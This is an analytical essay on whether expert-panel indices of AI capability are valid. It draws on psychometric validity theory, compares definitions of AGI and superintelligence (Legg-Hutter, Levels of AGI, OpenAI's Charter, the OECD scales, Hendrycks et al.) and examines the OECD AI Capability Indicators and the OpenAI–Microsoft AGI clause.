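# Validity of Expert-Judged Indices of AI Capability

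## What an expert-judged index is and what it means for it to be valid

An expert-judged index of AI capability is a number or level based mainly on a panel of experts' judgments of what AI can do. The experts, most of them computer scientists, rate AI in domains such as language, reasoning or handling objects. The publisher reports the ratings by domain or combines them into one figure. Some indices express that figure as a share of the distance to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across the range of cognitive tasks, or to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all of them. The main example comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, which first collected such ratings in 2016 and now publishes a set of AI Capability Indicators.

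The alternative is direct measurement, which means scoring AI systems on tasks they attempt, usually with a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. One argument for asking experts instead is that such testing has gaps. In their account of the OECD's methods, Baret, Révai and colleagues complain that benchmarks often cover narrow tasks, that nobody synthesises the results into broad areas a policy maker would recognise, and that many benchmarks allow no comparison with people. Models also quickly reach the top of a standard benchmark. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* names social interaction and creativity as abilities with no good test. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions against the capabilities that matter under the European Union's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned the tendency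 to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliability of performance. None concerned self-replication, evading human oversight or autonomous AI development.

This shows a need for some other source of information, but not that experts can supply it. Where tests are plentiful, an expert can read the results. People most want expert judgement where there are no tests, but there the expert has to rely on demonstrations, papers and personal experience, and nobody has anything to check the answer against.

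Benchmarks are also an unreliable standard. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About a fifth did not define what they measured, nearly half of the definitions given were contested, and only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. If a panel and a benchmark disagree, it is therefore not obvious which is wrong.

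### Scores, ratings and forecasts

A researcher can use a question from an adult literacy test to assess AI in three ways. The researcher can give the question to an AI system and mark the answer, which yields a test score for that system under those conditions. The researcher can instead ask a computer scientist whether current AI could answer it, which yields a rating of present capability. This rating concerns AI in general, and the expert may never have seen any system attempt the question. Or the researcher can ask the expert whether AI will be able to answer it in five years, which yields a forecast. The OECD's 2016 pilot study collected both ratings and forecasts, using questions from its Survey of Adult Skills.

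A test score misleads if the question was in the system's training data. An expert's rating misleads if the expert has not heard of the one system that can do the task, or interprets "could answer" differently from other experts. But a rating has a right answer today. Baret and colleagues stress that theirs is "not primarily a forecasting task" and that current capabilities should be knowable. In principle, someone could build the missing test and check the rating within a month, whereas a forecast can't be checked until its date arrives. A poor record at predicting when breakthroughs will happen is therefore weak evidence that the same experts misjudge current capabilities.

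An index can combine expert judgement with direct measurement. The OECD, for example, sets its levels from whatever test results exist and uses expert judgement to fill the gaps. Because such a level partly summarises test results, its agreement with the benchmarks used to set it is very little evidence that it is valid.

### Reliability and the kinds of validity

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) counts expert assessments as measurement instruments, alongside benchmarks and user studies. Ordinary measurement theory, most of which comes from psychology and education, therefore applies to them.

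Suppose several teachers rate the intelligence of the same pupils from 1 to 5. Intelligence is a *construct*, an attribute that people cannot observe directly but infer from what a pupil does. The number of sums a pupil got right on Friday is not a construct, since anyone can count it.

*Reliability* is the extent to which repeated or parallel ratings of the same thing agree. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* sets out classical test theory, which splits an observed score O into a true score T and a random error E, so that O = T + E. If the teachers' errors are independent, averaging over n teachers divides the variance of the error by n, so nine teachers cut its typical size to a third. If the teachers also share a bias b, such as favouring pupils who speak well, the average becomes T + b plus a small error. Adding more teachers doesn't remove b, so the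 teachers can agree closely and still all be wrong in the same direction.

Experts also find it hard to agree, even when they have the evidence in front of them. Bean and colleagues had two reviewers code each of 46 benchmark papers and found a mean agreement of 0.524, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading the ratings as a measure of intelligence. The evidence comes in several kinds:

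- Content validity: the ratings take in the whole of intelligence and not just arithmetic.
- Convergent validity: they agree with other measures of intelligence, such as a written test.
- Discriminant validity: they stay separate from measures of different things, such as handwriting or the parents' income.
- Predictive validity: they predict a relevant outcome that comes later, such as how the pupils do at secondary school.

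In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) named two general ways an assessment can fall short of validity. It can be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, or its scores can vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. Most assessments have both problems to some degree.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, recall that psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements. Later, psychologists came to trust the scale over the teachers. If a child scored 135 and three teachers called the child stupid, psychologists asked what had distorted the teachers' view. The measurement of temperature developed similarly. People first judged temperature by touch and found that a mercury column roughly matched their judgements. They then found that observers agreed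 better on the column's readings and that it gave more regular melting points. Kinetic theory later explained why the column worked. Expert ratings of AI may, like touch, be a fallible first standard that better instruments will replace. That role is respectable, but it requires the ratings to track the construct at least roughly.

Cronbach and Meehl were less comfortable with expert ratings as a final standard. In one of their examples, a psychiatrist rates a patient as "rigid", and the deciding factor is that the patient straightened a desk blotter. A formal test that counts dots in a drawing might sample rigidity just as well, or as poorly.

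### Four accounts of validity

Theorists disagree about what validity is, and the disagreement affects what evidence one should ask of an AI index.

For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, the web of lawlike relations that tie it to observations and to other constructs. A test is valid to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, but a test meant to measure creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of that correlation is 0.16, so at least 16% of the test's reliable variation is not creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires creativity, we can tentatively conclude that at least 36% of the variation is creativity, which puts creativity's share between 36% and 84%.

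Cronbach and Meehl's method is hard to apply to an index of AI for two reasons. First, the index's users have to accept much the same nomological network. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of aggressiveness. If one person means open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that persuades the second person that a test is valid will count against it for the first. People can also mean different things by "general intelligence". Second, there may be too few cases. A psychologist correlates scores across hundreds of pupils, but a panel that rates "current AI" has one subject, observed on a handful of dates, and almost any two series that rise over the same years will correlate. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers Cronbach and Meehl's account the best one for language models, partly because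 researchers can easily run many tests on the same model. An expert panel gets that benefit only if it rates individual systems. Even psychologists seldom validate their measures this way, according to Schimmack in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

Messick held that validity is a property of what a score is taken to mean and of the actions based on it, not of the test itself. He explicitly applied this to ratings and judgements. A teacher's rating might support the conclusion that a child needs harder books but not that the child should leave school. Messick also counted the social consequences of using a score as part of its validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this uses one word for two incompatible concerns. For AI indices the objection seems right, at least as a reason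 to record the two concerns separately, because whether a government should act on a rating depends on costs and alternatives as well as on the rating's accuracy.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a simpler and stricter account, in which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Validation should then study how the attribute affects the scores. For a panel, this means studying how what AI systems can do affects an expert's impression, through papers, demonstrations and personal use, and how that impression becomes a rating. A rating that would have risen on publicity alone is not valid on this account, whatever it correlates with. Freiesleben doubts that the account suits language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner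 attribute. That doubt looks less damaging for expert ratings, where one can still ask whether a change in what AI can do caused the change in the rating.

Kane (1990) complained in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* that the literature covered how to collect many kinds of evidence but gave much less guidance on which kind a given case needs. Kane's answer, developed in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), is to write out the argument that leads from the responses to the published interpretation, including every inference and assumption, and then judge whether each is plausible.

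Freiesleben notes that some theorists treat these accounts as complementary. Kane's is the easiest to apply to an expert-judged index, because such an index involves many separate steps and each can fail for its own reasons. The network then supplies predictions to test, and Borsboom and colleagues' causal question applies to the experts.

### Reflective and formative indices

An index that combines several domains also needs a view of how the domains relate to the construct. In a *reflective* index the construct causes the domain scores. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, gives the standard form, which for a single domain i reads

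yᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

where η is the construct, yᵢ the score, λᵢ the strength of the link and εᵢ the error. The usual model of human intelligence is reflective, as *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* explains: a general ability shows itself in vocabulary, puzzles and so on.

In a *formative* index the domain scores make up the construct by definition:

c = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

where the x's are the domain scores and the w's are weights that someone has chosen or estimated. A consumer price index works like this. Rent and bread are ingredients of the cost of living, and nobody supposes that the cost of living causes the price of bread. (Kruasom calls this a composite, and keeps "formative" for a looser model in which the components cause a separate construct that has other, unlisted causes as well.)

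Reflective and formative indices need different evidence of validity. If an index is reflective, its domain scores should rise and fall together, a single common factor should account for most of that shared movement, and dropping one domain should slightly reduce reliability but change little else. If it is formative, correlations between domains are irrelevant, just as rent and bread prices may move in opposite directions without making a price index less valid. Its validity depends instead on whether the list of domains is complete, whether the weights are justified, and how far the total moves when either changes. Dropping a domain from a formative index can change what it measures.

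Researchers can confuse what contributes to a quality with what results from it. For example, *Satisfaction with quality of ICU care for patients and families* reports that the usual analysis of intensive-care questionnaires treats the answers as effects of satisfaction, when they are better understood as contributing to it.

If an AI system scores very high on language and very low on physical manipulation, a reflective reading treats this as evidence against a single general ability behind both, while a formative reading treats it as a mixed profile whose total depends on how much weight manipulation gets. If scores in all domains rise together, that does not prove there is a general ability. Kruasom warns that correlations can come from a common method or shared exposure. One panel of optimists rating every domain would produce such correlations, and so would a decade of heavy investment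 across the whole field.

Comparing scores over time also assumes that the same score means the same thing each year. *A widely used corporate digital-transformation index is not fully measurement-invariant* audits a published index that counts words in six categories. The audit's data were not enough to determine whether the six categories reflect one attribute or are separate components that together make up an index. Yet applied studies had compared the total across firms, sectors and years as if it were one quantity.

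### The claims behind a published reading

Suppose an index reports that AI has covered 60% of the distance to general intelligence. Written out in Kane's way, that reading depends on seven claims:

1. The people who run the index have defined general intelligence precisely enough to rate. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, observe that AI researchers tend to jump from a loose background concept straight to an instrument, with little explicit definition in between.
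2. The experts read the question as its authors intended.
3. The experts agree enough that a second panel of the same kind would have produced nearly the same figure.
4. Differences between raters do not drive the result. If two lenient experts replace two severe ones, the index can rise with no change in AI.
5. The rule for combining domains fits the construct, whether reflective or formative.
6. The figure matches other measures of general intelligence in AI, and does not match measures of something else, such as press attention, equally well.
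7. The figure predicts something that comes later, such as results on new tests or what people manage to do with AI.

The reading holds only if all seven claims hold, so it can't be more probable than the least likely of them. It is usually less probable. If the claims are independent and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all seven are true is about 48%. Strong support for one claim also doesn't make up for weak support for another, so using five hundred experts doesn't fix a vague definition.

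Not every interpretation of an index needs all seven. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured, and that a measure too weak to support a broad claim can still support a narrower one. "In November 2024 this panel placed AI at this level on this scale" needs hardly any of the seven, while "AI is 60% of the way to general intelligence" needs all of them and a scale on which 60% is meaningful.

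## Defining general intelligence and superintelligence precisely enough to measure

A reading such as "60% of the way to general intelligence" presupposes a definition of general intelligence precise enough to rate against. A short definition can sound clear without being that precise. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Two experts who fill these gaps differently will give the same system different ratings without either making a mistake.

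To support a rating, a definition has to fix five things:

- The range of tasks: whether it includes physical work, and who draws up the list.
- The human comparison group: average adults, skilled practitioners, the best person alive or a whole organisation.
- The performance threshold: whether the system must match that group or beat it, and by how much.
- The resources allowed: how much time, money, computing power and outside help the system may use, and the people too.
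- The unevenness tolerated: whether a system that is excellent at most tasks and hopeless at a few still qualifies.

Small changes in wording can greatly change experts' forecasts. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2042, but it was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation, so the second date should not be 56 years later. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, though it thinks the different definitions and framings explain part of it.

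### Five definitions of general intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the most exact definition in 2007. They consider an agent π that acts in an environment μ and collects rewards there, and they define its universal intelligence as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of about one in a thousand and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million, so simple environments count for most of the score.

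Nobody can compute K(μ), because that would require ruling out every shorter program, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine whether a program will ever stop. A researcher who finds a short program therefore has only an upper limit on K. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, adds that K also depends on which universal computer runs the programs. The values of K for two such computers differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as the length of a program that translates one machine's code into the other's.

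The formula also makes no reference to humans. It places every agent on a continuum without marking any point as general intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, uses the score only as conceptual background. It suggests that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks of current and future human interest. That would make the score more relevant, but someone would again have to decide which tasks to include.

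Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, took a more practical approach in *Levels of AGI* (2024), grading performance against people who have the relevant skill. An "Emerging" system equals or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. A general system reaches a level if it performs that well on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. As Aguilera Briones notes, *Levels of AGI* rated the frontier language models of the time "Emerging" and treated "Competent AGI" as closest to what most people had meant by "AGI".

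This definition sets a clear threshold but barely specifies the tasks. Morris and colleagues called for a "living benchmark" to which researchers would keep adding tasks. The comparison group also varies. Genewein and colleagues adopt "Competent AGI" as their own definition but describe it as median human level on most cognitive tasks, rather than the median level of skilled adults. These standards are very different for programming, because the median programmer can write a computer program and the median adult can't.

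OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This wording is attractive because wages and prices show which tasks matter. But "most" could refer to the number of tasks, the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn, and the definition leaves unclear whether manual work counts. The standard also changes as machines take over tasks. Once machines translate documents for almost nothing, translation makes up a smaller part of the economy, although it is no easier than before.

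Paraphrases have also changed this definition. Fortune (2025) described it as performing most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better, which leaves out manual work and requires only matching people, not outperforming them. When OpenAI announced Microsoft's investment in 2019, it described an AGI as able to master a field to world-expert level and to master more fields than any one human. A system could outperform ordinary workers at most jobs and still fall well short of that standard.

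The OECD proposes calling a system AGI when it reaches level 5, the top level, which stands for full human equivalence, on all nine of its capability scales, including manipulation and robotic intelligence. The rule is simple to apply once a panel has placed AI on each scale, but a system at level 5 on eight scales and level 4 on manipulation would not be AGI. That seems too strict if the construct is intelligence, since nobody thinks a person who loses the use of their hands becomes less intelligent. The rule makes more sense as a measure of the ability to do whatever people do, which may be closer to what a government wants to know when planning for its workforce.

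In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) leave out physical skills because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors and limbs. They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide these abilities into ten domains. Three concern memory (working memory, and the storage and retrieval of long-term memories) and two concern the senses (visual and auditory processing). The other five are speed, mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, general knowledge, and reading and writing. An AI's score is the sum of up to 10 points from each domain, and AGI means 100. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. In August 2026 the project page still gave scores for only these two models, so the 57 describes AI as it was in 2025.

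Of the five definitions, this one comes closest to something a rater could use, because it breaks each domain down into narrower abilities and gives example questions. It is still not a fixed test, since Hendrycks and colleagues say that anyone can assess the tasks by hand and supplement them with the best evaluations available at the time, so two assessors could reach different totals. A well-educated adult would also probably score below 100. The sample general knowledge questions ask for the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and most graduates would miss at least one of these. Hendrycks and colleagues say they do not want to compare AI with the combined knowledge of all educated people, but requiring full marks in every domain moves the standard closer to that comparison.

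| Definition | Tasks | People | Threshold | Resources | Unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | All computable environments | None | None, a continuous score | Unlimited | Averaged out |
| Morris and colleagues ("Competent") | Wide range of non-physical tasks, no fixed list | Skilled adults | 50th percentile | Open | Allowed on a minority of tasks |
| OpenAI's Charter | Economically valuable work | "Humans" | Outperform | Open, but highly autonomous | Allowed outside "most" work |
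| OECD | Nine scales, some physical | "Human equivalence" | Level 5 | Open | None |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive domains | Well-educated adult | 100 points | Time, through the speed domain | None at 100 points |

The resources column is the weakest, and this matters more for AI than for people. A system may fail a problem on one attempt but solve it on one of a thousand. Whether it has matched a person who solved the problem in an hour depends on who picks out the right attempt and what the thousand attempts cost. Two experts can report honestly and still disagree if one has seen the expensive version of a system and the other has used the cheap version.

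### Whether a theory of human abilities fits machines

The ten domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over more than a century by giving people many tests and grouping the tests on which the same people tended to do well. The groups therefore describe how abilities vary together among humans, and abilities may not vary together in the same way among machines.

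GPT-5's scores suggest that abilities that go together in people may not go together in a machine. It got 9 out of 10 for general knowledge and 0 for long-term memory storage. This combination would be close to impossible in a person, because people acquire knowledge by storing it. A language model acquires most of its knowledge in training and may then be unable to retain anything new while people use it. This also makes the tests less informative about machines. A short vocabulary test, for example, is good evidence of a person's wider command of language because the two go together in people, but it is much weaker evidence of a machine's.

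Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, objects instead that people usually define AGI by results, so a model of human cognition can guide a definition but can't be sufficient for one. Chojecki expects general intelligence to come from many agents working together, and it is not obvious what such a group's working memory would be, or why anyone would need to know it if the group got the work done.

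Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so there is nowhere else to look. I think they could give a better reply, though they put it differently. The definition concerns only whether AI matches a person, so the domains have to cover what people can do, regardless of how the machine does it.

That reply works if the AGI score is a formative checklist, but not if it is a reflective measure. Hendrycks and colleagues lean towards the reflective reading when they refer to "critical deficits in foundational cognitive machinery".

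A checklist drawn from tests of people may omit abilities that people take for granted and machines lack. For example, test designers seldom check whether an adult gives the same answer when a question is reworded, because nearly all adults do.

### 103 researchers and one definition

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews gave one definition of AGI to 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the definition was a system able to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% said such a system already exists, 24.3% expected one within two years, 19.4% expected one in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible.

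The 22.3% amounts to 23 people. The respondents do not represent the whole field, and even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The Cybernews survey is therefore better evidence of disagreement than of how many researchers hold each view. Of the respondents, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while nearly a quarter thought it had already arrived.

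Respondents given the same definition still gave different answers, and the survey can't show why. Some may know of capabilities that others have missed. Others may agree on every fact about current systems but differ over what counts as "a wide range" or "a well-trained person". An index that averages their answers mixes these two kinds of disagreement. The 22.3% figure is a share of respondents, so it does not mean that AI is 22.3% of the way to AGI.

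Respondents were more reserved about superintelligence, which the survey described as considerably surpassing the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that only 5.9% said it exists and 69.6% said it needs a breakthrough. Respondents evidently distinguished the two thresholds, which modestly supports the survey's wording.

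### One uneven system under three definitions

People can agree on GPT-5's scores and still disagree about whether it has general intelligence. The model scored 10 out of 10 for reading and writing, 10 for mathematics, 9 for knowledge, 7 for reasoning and 6 for auditory processing. It scored 4 each for working memory, memory retrieval and visual processing, 3 for speed and 0 for memory storage.

Under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues the answer is no, because the total is 57 and the standard is 100.

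To apply the Cybernews definition, suppose that a score of 6 out of 10 corresponds to a well-trained person. GPT-5 then reaches that level in five of the ten domains, including reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Anyone who considers five domains "a wide range" would call GPT-5 AGI. The definition sets no minimum for the other five domains, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage does not count against it.

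Applying the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter requires an assumption about the economy. Suppose, using invented figures, that 35% of wages pay for physical work, 50% for desk work that relies on what people learned in earlier weeks, and 15% for self-contained desk work. Suppose also that GPT-5 outperforms people at any desk work its memory permits. Without outside help, it outperforms them at work that earns 15% of wages, so it is not AGI. If it is allowed to keep notes in a file, and the notes make up for its missing memory, the share rises to 65% and it is AGI. The classification changes only because of the resources allowed, which the Charter's definition does not specify.

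Aguilera Briones made a similar comparison of definitions, using the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under definitions based on task performance. It did not support the claim under definitions based on levels of capability or psychological tests, or under François Chollet's definition, which equates intelligence with how efficiently a system learns new skills. The result was inconclusive under the economic definitions because evidence that AI was replacing labour was lacking. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone and asks others to repeat the exercise, but the result is consistent with the example above. Researchers who use these definitions are measuring different quantities, so more test results alone will not resolve their disagreement.

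### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a great deal of money depended on one of these definitions. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reports that under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest investor, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The 2019 contract, which became public as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, defined AGI in nearly the same words as the Charter, as techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* reports.

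A later agreement reportedly added a financial test. In December 2024 The Information described documents under which AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants can measure profit far better than anyone can measure "most economically valuable work". But profit depends on prices, competition and costs. A narrow system that designed profitable drugs could pass the test, and a fully general one that its owner gave away could fail it. The threshold gains reliability by measuring something other than general intelligence. (The reported wording also refers to the ability to generate profits, so someone might still have had to judge a forecast.)

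Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, and Fortune reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. OpenAI (2025) then announced that an independent expert panel would verify any such declaration. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first.

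The panel would have served as an expert-judged index with two levels, AGI and not AGI, with billions of dollars depending on the result. The companies had not said who would sit on it, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant, as The Decoder complained. The panel's independence would have dealt with OpenAI's conflict of interest, but its members would still have had to decide whether to count manual work and how to treat a system with GPT-5's profile.

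In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged. Two months later OpenAI (2026) announced new terms, under which its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies, which is the natural reading, although the companies did not say so. The companies' statements confirm the panel and the later terms, but the $100 billion threshold comes from The Information's report.

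### Definitions of superintelligence

I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Both definitions make the breadth clear, though Bostrom's "virtually all" allows some unspecified weaknesses. Good's also identifies the comparison group, since the machine has to beat the cleverest person at each activity. Neither definition specifies how much "far" or "greatly" is, or what resources the machine and the people may use.

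Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence in more detail, as a system that reliably outperforms a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single task. The system must do this on virtually all tasks of human interest and finish each one in perhaps a tenth of the experts' time or less. The experts may use only the technology and knowledge available in 2010. Genewein and colleagues include that date because people become more capable as their tools improve, so a standard based on "humans" keeps rising. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer.

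They also consider defining a system as superintelligent if adding a large group of humans to it makes practically no difference to its performance. They set this definition aside, partly because it might set a much higher bar and partly because it could lead people to conclude, mistakenly, that humans would no longer matter.

Their main definition addresses tasks, people and resources better than the older ones do, but nobody can run the comparison. Even 10,000 experts working for ten years would mean 100,000 person-years on one task, and nobody can return those experts to 2010. The definition is clear enough to debate, but applying it still depends on expert judgement of what such a group would have achieved, perhaps based on the record of real research fields.

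Chojecki proposes a test that somebody could actually run. An AI system and a team of experts attempt the same tasks, grouped into families, under the same constraints. For each family F the margin is

m(F) = (q_A − q_H) / (s / √n)

where q_A and q_H are the average quality scores of the AI and the experts, from 0 to 1, s is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences between them, and n is the number of tasks. Chojecki suggests a threshold of 2, which corresponds to roughly 95% confidence, and asks for superiority in at least 95% of families.

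Suppose a family has 25 tasks, the AI averages 0.80, the experts average 0.70 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.20. The denominator is 0.20/5 = 0.04, so the margin is 0.10/0.04 = 2.5 and the AI passes. With nine tasks and the same averages, the margin is 1.5 and it fails. With 400 tasks, an average advantage of only 0.02 gives a margin of 2 and the AI passes.

The last case shows the main weakness, which is that the margin measures how sure we can be that the AI is better, not how much better it is. With enough tasks, a system barely ahead of the experts would clear the threshold, but Good and Bostrom had in mind one far ahead. Also requiring a minimum gap, say 0.20, would help, except where the experts already average 0.95 and only 0.05 is left to gain. Small families are a problem too. Chojecki allows as few as five tasks, and a margin of 2 then gives only about 88% confidence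 on the usual statistical assumptions.

Chojecki also requires, among other things, that the system's self-improvement not be slowing down in most families. A system that beat every team of experts at everything but had stopped improving would not qualify. This seems a mistake in a definition of capability, because how fast a system is improving is separate from what it can do now.

### Why there is no human scale above the best humans

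Tests of human ability score people relative to one another. An IQ score, for instance, reflects how rare a result is, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The highest expected score among eight billion people is around 195, so an IQ of 250 for a machine would not describe its position among people. Morris and colleagues' top level, "Superhuman", has the same limitation because it includes every system that outperforms all humans, whether it is slightly better than the best person or a thousand times better.

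Measuring the difficulty of questions raises the same problem. Test designers usually estimate difficulty from the share of people who answer correctly, so all the questions that nobody can answer look equally hard. Hernández-Orallo observes that using AI systems instead of people does not help, because the difficulty of an unsolved question can't be predicted from the results of any population of test takers.

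Hernández-Orallo's alternative is to calculate difficulty from the question itself. The test asks a model to continue a sequence, such as a list of Mediterranean countries in clockwise order, and its difficulty depends on the simplest rule that produces the answer. The measure is a version of Levin complexity,

Kt = min over p of [ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p)]

where p is a rule that gives the right continuation, ℓ(p) is the cost of stating it in bits and τ(p) is the number of steps needed to carry it out. A small language model sets the cost of each rule, so a phrase familiar from human culture is cheap. Each extra bit doubles the search needed to find the answer. Because the designer starts from the rule, the designer can estimate the difficulty of a question that no person or machine has yet solved.

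Across twelve language models, success fell as the number of bits rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The models' abilities on this scale also correlated at 0.76 with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. These results are good evidence that a scale can continue past the strongest current system, at least for finding patterns in sequences. However, the scale is not anchored to human performance, so researchers can use it to find that one model is 50 bits ahead of another, but not to determine how many bits amount to superintelligence.

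Expressing progress toward superintelligence as a percentage requires a defined endpoint, which is missing. The Singularity Index, for example, places superintelligence at 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, but Caruso (2026), in *Frontier Watch*, concedes that this endpoint is "not crisply operationalized". Each expert has to decide where 1.0 lies, so two experts who both answer 0.6 may have different endpoints in mind.

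## How the existing indices are built

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators describe each level in words, which avoids an undefined endpoint. A rater who places AI at level 3 for vision can point to a sentence about lighting and the appearance of objects, and another rater can dispute the rating. But the OECD's own ratings give some reason to doubt that the descriptions lead different raters to the same answer.

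### The nine OECD scales

The OECD released a beta version of the indicators on 3 June 2025 after five years of development. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped the OECD write a five-level scale for each of nine human abilities. The levels are ordered by difficulty for AI, from level 1, which covers problems that AI solved long ago, to level 5, which covers every aspect of the human ability. Moving up a level is meant to require a new kind of performance, not just a higher score on the same tasks. In late 2024, 25 researchers from AI, psychology and education reviewed the work. Some judged whether the whole set was comprehensive, and others judged single scales in their own field.

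AI's rating on a scale is the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably. The experts used benchmarks, competitions and analyses of individual systems where they could, and their own judgement elsewhere. Standard tests are common in the middle of the scales but scarce near the top, so a claim that AI falls short of level 5 is more often a matter of opinion than a claim that it has reached level 3. This is a problem for the OECD's proposed definition of AGI, which depends entirely on level 5.

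OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* (2025) gives the ratings, which describe AI as of November 2024.

| Scale | Level | What AI can do at that level | Systems behind the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Understand and produce meaning in text, speech and images, in many languages | Language models such as GPT-4o |
| Social interaction | 2 | Detect emotion from tone and context, recall past encounters | GPT-4o, Sony's AIBO robot |
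| Problem solving | 2 | Combine qualitative and quantitative reasoning on conventionally framed professional problems | Rule-based planning and checking programs |
| Creativity | 3 | Produce valuable results that depart significantly from training data | AlphaZero, a game-playing program |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Monitor its own understanding, cope with partly incomplete information | Language models |
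| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Generalise from very large datasets, but not learn in real time | Language models and other generative AI |
| Vision | 3 | Cope with some variation in lighting and objects | Leading vision systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | Handle varied shapes and moderately pliable materials in controlled settings | Factory robot arms |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Carry out short, well-defined tasks in mostly static settings | Delivery robots, industrial automation |

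Each rating describes the best system of any kind, so no single system had this profile. Language models were rated only level 2 for creativity, and OECD's *From PISA to AI* (2025), the project team's launch article, puts them at level 1 for problem solving. A reader who took the nine ratings as a description of ChatGPT would overrate its creativity and problem solving.

Rating each scale by its best system makes sense for tracking the state of the art, but it fits badly with the AGI rule. Nine separate programs, each at level 5 on one scale and useless on the other eight, would satisfy the rule. Most people would want one system to have all nine abilities before calling it general.

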